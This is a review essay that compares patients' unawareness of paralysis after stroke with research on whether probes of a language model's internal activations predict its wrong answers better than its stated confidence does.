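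Finally, a patient may know about the deficit but not its consequences, as TD did in the interview. *Understanding motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* suggests that such patients may form a separate subtype. Alternatively, they may just have trouble working out what follows from the paralysis. A patient who reasons poorly could fail to realize that using a knife and fork takes two working hands, even without any special loss of awareness.

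Each of these splits has an ordinary explanation in some patients. Together, they make it hard to call a patient aware or unaware without specifying what the patient is aware or unaware of and which question the patient was answering.

### Three levels of awareness

Crosson and colleagues proposed the best-known hierarchy in 1989, for people in rehabilitation after a head injury. It has three levels:

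- Intellectual awareness is knowing, in general terms, that one has a problem.
- Emergent awareness is recognising the problem while it is happening.
- Anticipatory awareness is foreseeing the problem and planning around it.

Someone whose memory is poor after an accident might only know that it is poor. They might also notice when they lose track of a conversation, or go further and write a list before going shopping. In a strict hierarchy, each of these levels depends on the one below, so a person who writes the list must be able to notice lapses, and noticing lapses requires knowing that their memory can fail.

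Beccherle and colleagues apply the three levels to AHP. Patients who know about their paralysis have anticipatory awareness, because they can say at once that they cannot clap. Some deniers have emergent awareness and realise they are paralysed only when they have to clap. Others have only intellectual awareness. They know that they have had a stroke and that strokes can cause such problems, but even after failing to move, they still say they can.

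A denier can seem to reach the levels out of order. One who recognises the paralysis while trying to clap has emergent awareness, but has just denied the paralysis in the interview and so seems to lack the intellectual awareness that should come first. Moro and colleagues count knowing that one is in hospital for rehabilitation as a degree of intellectual awareness. This preserves the order, but it means that a patient can reach the lowest level without knowing about the paralysis.

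The hierarchy describes what people can report and plan for, so it also has no obvious place for implicit awareness. Implicit awareness would fit most naturally at the bottom, as information too weak to report. If so, anyone who notices the paralysis when they try to clap should also show this awareness, for example by taking hold of a tray near its middle. Moro and colleagues' second task can test this prediction.

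### Judging an action before, during and after

The same twelve deniers attempted five actions that take two hands: tying a knot, closing a coffee pot, clapping, dealing cards and cutting paper. They also did five that take one hand, such as combing their hair and pouring water into a glass. Before, during and after each attempt, the researchers asked how well the patient could do the action.

A patient scored 3 for recognising the problem as soon as the examiner asked for the action, 2 for recognising it during the attempt, 1 for admitting it only after failing, and 0 for still claiming success. The five two-handed actions gave a maximum of 15. The table compares the totals with the grasping results and with the number of unaware answers in the interview:

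| Patient | Emergent awareness (of 15) | Average shift of grasp | Unaware answers in the interview (of 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG | 14 | 0% | 17 |
| NC | 9 | 0% | 17 |
| SG | 8 | 10.2% | 17 |
| MD | 7 | 17.6% | 18 |
| PS | 6 | 9.0% | 1 |
| FG | 4 | 40.0% | 16 |
| CF | 4 | 27.0% | 19 |
| CB | 4 | 25.2% | 16 |
| GH | 4 | 19.5% | 17 |
| TD | 3 | 28.7% | 4 |
| DG | 3 | 28.1% | 18 |
| SA | 1 | 16.0% | 14 |

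Moro and colleagues credited AG, NC and SG with emergent awareness because they scored above the group's third quartile, 7.25. MD missed this cut-off by a quarter of a point. About a quarter of any group will score above its third quartile, so finding three such patients out of twelve is little evidence of how common emergent awareness is.

Most of the patients had denied the paralysis in the interview, yet every patient admitted trouble with at least one action. Together they admitted it for 43 of the 60 attempts, often only after failing. The denials were therefore much less firm than an interview score of 16 or 17 suggests, although admitting trouble with a knot is a smaller concession than admitting that the arm is paralysed.

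Repeated questions could have produced some of these admissions. If an examiner asks three times how well you can clap, you may suspect that your first answer was wrong. The one-handed actions help check for this, because the examiner asked about them in the same way and the patients performed them without error. A patient who came to doubt those answers too would have been responding to the questioning. Moro and colleagues also found no change in awareness after the ordinary cognitive tests, which suggests that the improvement came from attempting the actions.

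### Why the results do not fit a single scale

Patients with more emergent awareness tended to adapt their grasp less. Scores on the two tasks had a correlation of −0.68 (p = 0.014), and none of the three patients with emergent awareness was among the five with implicit awareness. If awareness ran along one scale, the two scores should have risen together.

AG shows the problem most clearly. She recognised before trying that she could not clap, deal cards, cut paper or close a coffee pot, which is close to anticipatory awareness. But she said she would lift the tea tray with two hands, and she took all five objects by the extreme right end. CB showed nearly the opposite pattern, shifting his grasp on the tray but admitting little during the two-handed actions.

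Emergent awareness does not look like a mild form of denial either. AG, NC and SG each gave 17 unaware answers in the interview, about as many as most of the other patients. Across all twelve patients, the correlation between unaware answers and emergent awareness, calculated from the published scores, is only 0.18.

Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, suggest that patients who insist that they have just moved have lost the ability to compare the movement they intended with what the arm did. Patients who recognise their failure can still make this comparison. Their earlier denial may come from knowing that arms can move and remembering moving theirs before the stroke, which they rely on until they try to move the arm and notice that it doesn't move. If so, the clinical scale treats two different problems as milder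 and more severe forms of the same one.

Twelve patients can support only part of this. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.17 to −0.90, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. The correlation also depends heavily on two patients, AG and NC. Recalculated from the published scores, it is −0.73 with all twelve patients and −0.46 without those two, which is no longer statistically significant. This is not a fair reason to reject the finding, because AG and NC are the patients who fit it best.

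The lack of overlap between the two groups is even weaker evidence. If five of twelve patients have one trait and three have an unrelated trait, there is about a 16% chance that no patient has both.

Time since the stroke may also have contributed. AG and NC took the tests after 33 and 22 days, earlier than most of the others. They had had less time to get used to using one hand, so they would keep grasping at the edge, and their awareness may still have been changing from day to day. The researchers varied the order of the two tasks between patients, so AG may have gained or lost awareness of her paralysis between them.

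The study therefore gives fair evidence that implicit and emergent awareness do not increase together, but weak evidence that having one makes the other less likely. The first claim alone counts against placing awareness on a single scale.

A larger study points the same way. Beccherle and colleagues describe the motor unawareness assessment, a 40-item test that an international group published in 2021 after giving it to 131 people with right-hemisphere strokes. The researchers used principal component analysis, which looks for groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. They found five groups, and explicit and implicit motor awareness were two of them. (The others concerned ownership of the limb, the sense of controlling it or of having moved it, and emotional reactions.)

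This result comes from more than ten times as many patients, but the split between explicit and implicit items may reflect how they were scored rather than two kinds of awareness. Explicit items are scored on what patients say and implicit items on what they do, and items scored by the same method tend to group together whatever they measure. Marks on history essays, for example, may correlate more closely with each other than with marks on multiple-choice history questions, even if both test the same knowledge.

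### Different damage for each kind of awareness?

Moro and colleagues also compared the scores of the eleven patients with right-hemisphere strokes with their brain damage. Poor implicit awareness was associated with damage to the middle temporal cortex and to the white matter in front of the basal ganglia. Poor emergent awareness was associated with damage to the insula, the cortex that covers it, and the upper temporal lobe. The link between emergent awareness and the insula fits Fotopoulou's idea that the insula helps turn information about the body into something the patient can acknowledge.

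The two lesion maps come from the same scores, so they aren't independent support for two kinds of awareness. When patients who do badly on one task tend to do well on the other, damage associated with a low score on the first will tend to be associated with a high score on the second. The maps were therefore unlikely to overlap much, even if the correlation between the tasks arose by chance. Moro and colleagues warn that these analyses may have low statistical power and need confirmation. They also had only CT scans, which show white matter imprecisely.

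### Modules cut off from awareness

McGlynn and Schacter designed their model to cover many kinds of unawareness, not just unawareness of paralysis. In their account, separate modules handle particular kinds of information, such as movement, faces or memory, and a person becomes aware of that information only when it reaches a shared conscious awareness system. Brain damage can disconnect a module from this system while the module goes on working.

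The model explains the narrow gaps in awareness well. If only the connection for the left leg fails, a patient can know about a bad memory and a paralysed arm and still deny that the leg is paralysed. If the shared system itself fails, the patient should be unaware of every deficit. The model also predicts implicit awareness, because a disconnected module can still influence behaviour. Covert face recognition in prosopagnosia fits this prediction.

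The model has more trouble explaining a connection that seems to come and go. AG knew she could not clap, so information about her left arm was reaching awareness in that task, but she planned to use the same arm for the tray. A supporter could say that the connection was weak and that enough information got through only when the action obviously required two hands. This explanation would need a measure of the connection's strength other than what the patient says. Without one, the model could account for any answer.

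The model does fit the case of BM, Ramachandran's patient. After he ran cold water into her ear, she admitted that she had been paralyzed for days, as if a broken connection had started to work. Her admission did not follow a failed attempt to move, so it was not emergent awareness as Moro and colleagues use the term.

Other patients have, like BM, regained awareness temporarily after this treatment, according to Bottini and colleagues. BM's case is important because of her claim about the past, which she may have remembered or may have worked out from being in hospital. To distinguish between these explanations, an examiner could describe five attempts to use the arm, only one of which took place, and ask the patient during stimulation which one she remembered.

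Electrical stimulation can restore awareness more selectively. Bottini and colleagues describe a patient who received a weak current over the right premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements. His awareness improved only for actions he was attempting with his eyes open. He still denied the paralysis when asked about actions he had not tried. If a single broken connection had caused his denial, repairing it should have helped in both cases, so he seems to have had at least two problems, one in noticing failures and another in what he believed about his arm.

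### Comparing performance with what one believes

The Cognitive Awareness Model, which Agnew and Morris proposed in 1998 for memory loss in Alzheimer's disease, distinguishes a personal data base from a set of comparators. The data base is a long-term record of what a person is like and can do, and the comparators check it against how well the person has just performed. When someone repeatedly fails at a task they used to manage, the comparators should detect the mismatch and the record should change.

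Awareness can then fail in at least two ways. Damage to the comparators stops the patient from noticing when an action fails. If the record no longer updates, the patient notices each failed action but later goes back to describing their abilities as they were before the stroke. The second problem would explain how deniers could admit trouble with 43 of 60 actions after denying the paralysis in an interview. It would also explain why the deniers in Besharati and colleagues' study, who became more aware after criticism, were about as unaware as before when tested one to three days later.

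Mograbi and Morris updated the model in 2013 after comparing implicit awareness in paralysis and dementia. They proposed two types of comparator and argued that damage to them produces different forms of anosognosia, including the split between implicit and explicit awareness. They also noted that some people with Alzheimer's disease react emotionally to failing at a task even though they deny having failed. Something must have detected the failure for these people to react to it.

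*The interaction between implicit and explicit awareness in anosognosia* (Moro, 2013), a commentary on their article, suggests that emergent awareness may connect the implicit and explicit kinds. On this view, attempting an action lets the patient report information that the brain already had, and perhaps helps to update the record.

Data from Moro's own group make this hard to accept as it stands. If emergent awareness connects the other two, patients with implicit awareness should be the most likely to develop it, because they have the information that the attempt is supposed to bring out. In the 2011 study, they were less likely to develop it. Moro also writes that emergent awareness leads patients to use corrective strategies that those with only implicit awareness do not use. But AG and NC never moved the hand towards the middle of a tray, which is one such strategy.

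The proposal could still be right about what happens over time. A patient might adapt a grasp in the second month and begin to admit the paralysis in the third, so few patients would show both at any one time. Researchers could settle this by testing the same patients every week, but not by comparing twelve people once.

### A belief that failures do not change

Fotopoulou has proposed an alternative to modules, based on the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report and revises its beliefs when the predictions are wrong. How far a belief changes depends on how reliable the brain takes the error to be. A simple version of the rule is

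new belief = old belief + w × (evidence − old belief)

where 1 means "my arm works", 0 means "my arm does not move", and w is the weight the brain gives to the evidence.

Suppose a patient's belief that the arm works starts at 1, and the patient then fails to move the arm ten times, so the evidence is 0 each time. If new evidence has a weight of 0.2, the belief falls to about 0.11, and the patient will probably say that the arm is paralysed. If the weight is 0.01 (both weights are invented), the belief falls only to about 0.90. In the second case the brain has registered every failure, but the patient still says, more or less sincerely, that the arm works.

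This explains why repeated failures and arguments have so little effect in AHP. It also allows for partial awareness, because a belief of 0.90 leaves a little doubt, perhaps enough to change how the patient grasps an object. Anything that raises the weight, such as criticism or cold water in the ear, should make the patient more aware for a while.

If the account has only one weight, however, it is another single scale. Patients who gave more weight to their failures should have become more aware in the two-handed actions and also adapted their grasp, so AG's results are as hard to explain with one weight as with the three levels. A fuller version could give each of the brain's many beliefs its own weight, from how the hand will move next to what kind of person one is, so that a patient can revise one belief and not another. But if every limb, question and task needs a separate weight, the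 account begins to look like the modules it was meant to replace.

This account would be easier to test if it predicted in advance which beliefs change together. For example, if criticism makes patients give more weight to failures in general, they should also become more aware of their other problems. Besharati and colleagues checked whether awareness of neglect improved, but they tested only three people, too few to tell.

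### Networks that strokes disconnect

Researchers studying brain damage in AHP first looked for one critical area, and different groups favoured the premotor cortex or the insula. More recently, researchers have also examined which connections the stroke has cut. They lay a drawing of the patient's damage over maps of nerve-fibre tracts in healthy brains and estimate which tracts pass through the damaged area.

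Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, compared 95 people with AHP and 79 who knew about their paralysis, all with right-hemisphere strokes. After allowing for age, the size of the damage, neglect and several other differences, they linked AHP to damage or disconnection in three systems. The premotor loop helps monitor movements. The limbic system deals with emotion and memory, including beliefs about oneself. The ventral attentional network helps people notice things that matter, such as an arm that has not moved.

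The researchers then compared statistical models using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one model predicts the data than another. Adding any one of four disconnected tracts to the patients' clinical details improved the prediction by a factor of 180 to 571, while adding damage to the insula alone improved it by a factor of only 1.2. The best model included all four tracts and three damaged areas, including the insula. This does not rule out a special role for the insula, but damage there is not enough to explain AHP.

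Pacella and colleagues conclude that awareness of movement needs all three systems to work together. Their result also fits a different explanation, in which some patients deny their paralysis mainly because they cannot monitor movement and others mainly because they do not update their beliefs. An average over 95 people that mixed these subtypes would also make every system look necessary. Testing how well each patient's pattern of disconnection predicts their kind of denial would help separate these explanations.

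The study also cannot show whether awareness is graded, because every patient in the AHP group scored 2 or 3 on the Bisiach scale, every patient in the comparison group scored 0, and nobody scored 1. Comparing the two ends of a scale is a good way to find differences in the brain, but it gives no information about the people in between. The scale also measures only explicit awareness, so the three systems may have little to do with whether a denier grasps a tray in the middle. Pacella and colleagues leave open whether the systems work in sequence or in parallel, which is much the same question as whether awareness has levels.

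Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, compared 28 published cases of anosognosia with 35 people who had weakness but no anosognosia, and reached a partly similar result. No brain area was damaged more in the deniers, but the deniers had more disconnection between areas of the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes and the insula. Two tracts were common to this study and Pacella and colleagues' four, but the cingulum, which connects parts of the limbic system, was not one of them.

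This is only modest support, because Monai and colleagues traced the damage from pictures in old articles, which often show one or a few slices of the brain. Neglect was also much more common among the deniers (22 of 28, against 12 of 35). The researchers could not adjust for this, so some of the disconnection may explain neglect rather than denial.

### A shared network for different deficits

Unawareness of blindness and unawareness of paralysis should depend on different networks if each deficit has its own system for awareness, and on the same network if there is one general system. *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia* (2023) looked for both patterns in 267 lesions that had caused vision loss or weakness, with or without awareness of the deficit. The researchers used lesion network mapping, which uses scans of healthy people (1,000 in this study) to find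 areas whose activity rises and falls with activity at the lesion's location.

Medical Xpress (2023) reports that Isaiah Kletenik and colleagues found networks specific to each deficit and a shared one centred on the hippocampus and the precuneus, which are both involved in memory. Kletenik, the corresponding author, suggests that people recognise a deficit by comparing what they now perceive with what they remember, and by updating their view of their own abilities. This account resembles the personal data base and comparators of the Cognitive Awareness Model.

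In *Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, Monai, Palacino and colleagues also report both damage specific to each deficit and shared disconnections, but they place the shared disconnections in the temporo-parietal cortex.

A dispute about lesion network mapping has since made the shared network less certain. In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues argued in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping* that the method gives much the same map for any condition. According to VU Amsterdam, every study uses the same standard map of healthy connections, so even randomly generated brain changes lead to the same general networks.

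Users of the method disagree. In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Askham (2026) reports that Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox reanalysed their data and say that testing whether a result is specific to a condition deals with the overlap. Van den Heuvel does not think that extra tests can repair the basic problem. František Váša, a neuroscientist outside both groups, told Askham that the truth probably lies in between. Cui, Zhu and colleagues also argue, in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, that the method can find networks specific to a symptom.

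The anosognosia study is partly protected from this criticism because it compared lesions in patients with and without awareness of their deficit, and a bias that affects both groups equally should largely cancel out. The critics would expect a faulty method to find a network common to two unrelated deficits, but not networks that differ between blindness and paralysis, so the common network most needs confirmation by another method. Pacella and colleagues' results are less exposed to the criticism because they came from maps of nerve fibres rather than of shared activity, but this study also had to estimate each patient's connections from the brains of healthy people.

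## Do a language model's internal states show that its answer is likely to be wrong?

Researchers can record an open language model's activations directly, whereas studies of brain connections rely on estimates. Probes fitted to these activations usually separate right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does. It is harder to show that the probes detect errors and not just difficult questions. Some of the information they pick up is also available from the model's text or output probabilities.

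*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) traces the idea that a model's internal states can show when its answer is likely to be wrong to a few earlier studies. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own proposed answers were true, and found that the probability a large model gave to "True" was fairly well calibrated. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. In 2024 Orgad and colleagues reported that a model may encode the right answer while producing a wrong one, and that the signals they found generalised poorly across datasets.

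### How to build a correctness probe

Kale built probes for five open models in these steps:

1. Collect answers. Kale used nine public datasets, three each for factual recall, logical reasoning and mathematics. Each model estimated its chance of success without solving the problem, then answered, and then estimated the chance that its answer was right.
2. Label them by comparing each final answer with the reference answer. Kale kept right and wrong answers each below 65% of the examples, so that a probe could not do well just by predicting the commoner outcome.
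3. Record activations. Kale saved the residual stream at the last token of each request for confidence, just before the model wrote a number, at every eighth layer.
4. Fit a probe for each layer. Kale reduced the thousands of activations to 128 numbers by principal component analysis and fitted the weights to the right and wrong labels.
5. Choose a layer and test it. Out of 1,800 examples, 972 went to fitting, 108 to choosing the layer and 720 to the final test.

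Researchers can also vary where they record. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* describes probes fitted to 3,000 trivia questions, at every layer and at several positions in the text, to map where the information appears. In Kale's models, calibration was usually best in the middle layers, around 16 to 24, and often worse in the last ones.

The final test needs new questions because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly by chance. In Tran's tests, a probe had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on the questions used to fit it, but 0.848 on questions left out of the fitting.

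### How much better is a probe than stated confidence?

The table compares Kale's probes with the confidence that the same five models stated after answering. The stated scores are averages over the models, and the probe scores add the improvements that Kale reports:

| Subject | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
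| Logical reasoning | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Across estimates made before and after the answer, the probes raised AUROC by 0.09 to 0.15 on factual recall and logical reasoning and by 0.05 to 0.07 on mathematics. At an AUROC of 0.74, the probe still misranks about one in four pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

The improvement in ECE is less impressive than it looks, because the probe learned from 972 graded answers how often the model was right on that kind of question, whereas Kale left the stated confidences uncorrected. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap for a forecasting model, with an ECE of 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. When the model stated a probability of 93%, it was right 70% of the time. Someone with a record of past forecasts could correct much of this overconfidence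 without looking inside the model.

ECE can even favour the less useful signal. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared corrected stated confidence, a probe and the agreement among ten sampled answers on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Corrected stated confidence had the best (lowest) ECE, at 0.037, against 0.050 for the probe. It did this by staying close to the models' average accuracy, like a weather forecaster who gives the same chance of rain every day. They therefore also measured resolution, which is higher when accuracy differs more between groups of answers with different confidence. Stated confidence scored 0.032, the probe 0.052, and agreement, which can be measured without access to activations, 0.064.

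Stated confidence is also a weak baseline for a probe. Ghosh and colleagues asked models to express their confidence as a number, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing. The three measures were barely correlated (−0.07 to 0.25). The number was 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, which leaves little room to rank answers by confidence.

### Is the probe only recognising hard questions?

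Before the models answered, Kale's probes predicted errors with AUROCs of about 0.72 on factual recall, 0.65 on logical reasoning and 0.64 on mathematics. In each subject, their advantage over chance was more than half that of the later probe. Because there was no error yet to detect, these early predictions must have relied on something like the difficulty of the question, which is enough to predict many wrong answers.

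Future confidence distillation, the technique that Kale's paper is named after, supports this reading. Kale trained a predictor on the activations from before the answer to predict the later probe's output instead of the right-or-wrong label. Its AUROC was 0.02 to 0.07 higher than that of an ordinary probe on the same activations. A graded target probably helps because it is less noisy, since the labels count a lucky guess as fully right, while the later probe might give it only 0.4. The activations from before the answer therefore predict the later probe's output fairly well.

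*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) tested the difficulty explanation directly. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for every token. In each logic puzzle, it had to use a few facts and rules to decide whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

The probe had to read the activations before the model stated an answer. An earlier test used everything up to the final-answer line, but by then 56% of the responses to one set of puzzles had already stated the correct conclusion, so the probe could have been picking up on an answer the model had already reached. Kirin therefore used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded responses that had already given an answer. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, while the log-probabilities of those tokens gave 0.515, barely above chance.

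Kirin then wrote 1,164 new puzzles and gave the comparison classifier six facts about each one, such as its length and the number of steps in its proof. With these facts and the log-probabilities, the classifier reached 0.681. A classifier using only the activations reached 0.683, and one using all of these inputs reached 0.734. Adding the activations therefore improved the score by about 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109. This borderline result also depended on how the questions were split, as the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random splits.

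To control for difficulty, Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time (95% confidence interval 64% to 83%). Puzzle difficulty therefore cannot fully explain the probe's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The signal may also be present in the text, though. A simple classifier given only the words of the puzzle and the same 48 tokens picked the right answer in 75% of the pairs. Both the classifier and the probe may have been detecting how early the answer appeared. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer came sooner in the text than the right one, but only 52% of the time otherwise. Kirin checked this timing after seeing the main result, so the pattern needs confirmation. The same kind of comparison gave 53% on school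 mathematics problems and 57% on a closely related model, and neither result was clearly different from chance.

A text classifier also did well in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, whose probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree with one another, not whether they were right. In 9 of 11 tests of factual recall, a classifier based on the words of the question matched or beat the probe at the first layer where the probe worked. But in their published figures, the probe at its best layer was ahead in all 11 tests, by 0.04 to 0.13. Choosing the best of 21 layers overstates the probe's advantage, but its lead in every test suggests that later layers contain some useful information beyond the question's wording.

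Finding the point where a solution goes wrong is harder than predicting the result. According to *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes did worse at finding this point than a simple rule based on length in all 20 runs.

### What the output probabilities already contain

Even when a probe predicts errors better than the model's stated confidence does, the model's output probabilities may provide the same information. Tran compared four signals on Qwen2.5-7B's short answers to 195 trivia questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, close to chance. The probe reached 0.85, as did two measures based on output probabilities: the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and P(True), the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true.

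This matters for Kale's results because Kale compared the probes with stated confidence but not with token probabilities. The two do not always match. In Kirin's logic puzzles, token probabilities early in the reasoning were almost useless, so they may work better for a short factual answer than for the opening of a long argument.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It credits a model with hidden knowledge of a set of facts only if a score computed from the model's activations ranks right answers above wrong ones more often than any score computed from its output probabilities. It counts correctly ranked pairs of right and wrong answers, much as AUROC does, but separately for each question.

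They give the example of a question about which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, produced these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
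| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The model would most likely say BMW, although the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. However, the probe scores "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group", and it gives every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct.

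Gekhman and colleagues repeated this with about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe ranked answers better than every score based on output probabilities in all three models. The average advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. A random ranking would rarely do this. The model never produced the correct answer to 56% of the questions. If each of those had 20 wrong candidates, for example, a random ranking would put the correct answer first in about 5% of them, or about 3% of all the questions.

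Question difficulty cannot explain these rankings, because all the candidates answer the same question. But the probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions of the same kinds, so it could have learned what correct answers tend to look like, for instance that a more specific company name is more often right. A classifier trained on the same answers without the activations would show how much this affects the rankings.

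The result also concerns different information from the error signal in Kale's study. A model can encode that "BMW" is doubtful without encoding that "Volvo Buses" is right, just as a person can doubt a half-remembered name without being able to correct it. Gekhman and colleagues make the same distinction and argue that judging single answers may reveal only uncertainty. Their evidence for hidden facts is therefore stronger than most evidence from correctness probes, but it does not show that a model has registered that it made a particular error.

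### A probe that follows the answer the model keeps

If a probe measures whether an answer is right, its output should not change when the model repeats the same wrong answer. Tran tested this by fitting a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, freezing the probe's weights, and continuing the conversation. In one condition, the user asked the model to answer again and to change its answer only if it was sure the first was wrong.

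After this request, 81 initially wrong answers were still wrong. On questions left out of the fitting, the probe's estimate that such an answer was correct rose by an average of 0.32. Probes fitted to shuffled labels did not show a rise this large, so the longer conversation alone does not explain it. The estimate also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer.

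Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, and calls its output a "persistence readout". After users suggested wrong answers, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65, while P(True)'s stayed at about 0.86. A probe can therefore predict errors well on first answers but much less well after one more message.

This evidence comes mainly from one model. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise on questions left out of the fitting (0.20), Qwen2-7B showed no clear change, and the estimate fell in Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B. Tran also designed these checks after seeing the first results. The checks show that a correctness probe can follow persistence, but not that most probes do.

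*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a probe that was far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence on factual questions. However, it did not detect wrong answers that the model gave consistently, which are the closest match to a patient's firm denial. Using the probe to choose among several answers worked about as well as taking the most common one. These results would make sense if the probe partly measures how consistently the model gives an answer, since inconsistent answers are more often wrong.

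### Does a probe work on other kinds of question?

A probe that detected errors in general should work on questions unlike those used to train it, but Kale's predictors did so only partly. With 500 training examples, their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.19 on the same dataset and 0.27 on a different dataset in the same subject. The confidence that the models stated before answering had an ECE of about 0.35, so the predictors lost about half of their advantage when the dataset changed. When the subject changed, such as from factual recall to mathematics, they did not consistently outperform an ordinary probe.

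*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also found that probes generally failed on new tasks. Probes for different tasks used nearly perpendicular directions, so moving the model's internal state along one probe's direction barely changes another probe's reading. This suggests that each probe detects a signal of correctness specific to one kind of task, and that no single signal marks wrong answers across all tasks.

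A probe's failure to transfer does not rule out a shared signal, though. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports on probes trained on several kinds of truth and honesty in Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on, but some did badly on others, and one fell to about 0.28, well below chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. The probes trained on a single kind may have picked up details that happened to go with truth in that material.

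A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they misclassified nearly every negated statement. Tests on plain statements alone would not have revealed these errors, which disappeared in the middle layers.

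There is also evidence that probes can transfer to new kinds of questions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on a broad multiple-choice exam and found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally ranked answers better than probes trained on the exam itself. The probe in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* still ranked answers usefully on competition mathematics, although its probabilities were no longer accurate.

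Much of this work on transfer is about whether a statement is true, not whether the model's own answer is likely to be wrong. A model may handle simple facts well and still have no internal sign that it has made a mistake in a long calculation. For errors, there is stronger evidence for probes that work within one subject than for a single probe that works across all subjects.

### Which models researchers have tested

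Most of these results come from open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Kale's largest was Qwen3-32B, and the work on truth and honesty used models with up to 70 billion. Kale ran all five open models with 4-bit quantization, which can degrade performance, so their scores may differ from those of the unquantized versions.

Kale could measure only stated confidence in two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, because their developers do not provide access to the activations. The confidence that GPT-5.4 stated after answering had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.75 across the three subjects, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had 0.70 to 0.79, compared with averages of 0.59 to 0.66 for the open models. On factual recall, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.08, slightly lower than the 0.10 that the probes achieved on the open models. A probe may therefore add less in a model whose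 stated confidence is already this informative, but testing that would require access to its activations.

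## Why does the hidden signal not reach what the model says?

Miao and Ungar describe the gap between a probe's estimates and a model's stated confidence as a readout failure. In their view, the model has a good estimate of its own accuracy, but the process that produces the stated confidence does not use it. Another possibility is that the model evaluates its answer, but a later step inflates the result.

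### Separate directions for accuracy and confidence

Miao and Ungar used three prompts. The first asked the model to solve a problem and did not mention confidence. The second asked the model to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. The third, joint prompt asked for a rating and then a solution. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything.

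They fitted one probe to predict how often the model solved each problem and another to predict the confidence it stated. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained as a chat assistant, the first probe's readings at layer 21 correlated with accuracy at 0.80. On test questions, the best accuracy probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the best confidence probe explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

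A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so their directions were nearly at right angles.

Moving the activations along one probe's direction barely changes the other probe's reading at that layer, so the two probes do not rely on the same direction. The same is true of the nearly perpendicular probes for different tasks.

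But the readings of two perpendicular probes can still be closely related. Towns along a road that runs north-east have latitudes and longitudes that rise together, although north and east are at right angles. For probes with weights **w** and **v**,

covariance of the two readings = **w**ᵀ Σ **v**

where Σ describes how the activations vary together from question to question. The cosine similarity depends only on **w** and **v**, so it leaves Σ out.

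Chance would also produce near-right angles. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream, typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero. Even when the two signals are at right angles, a later layer can combine them by reading both directions and adding the results.

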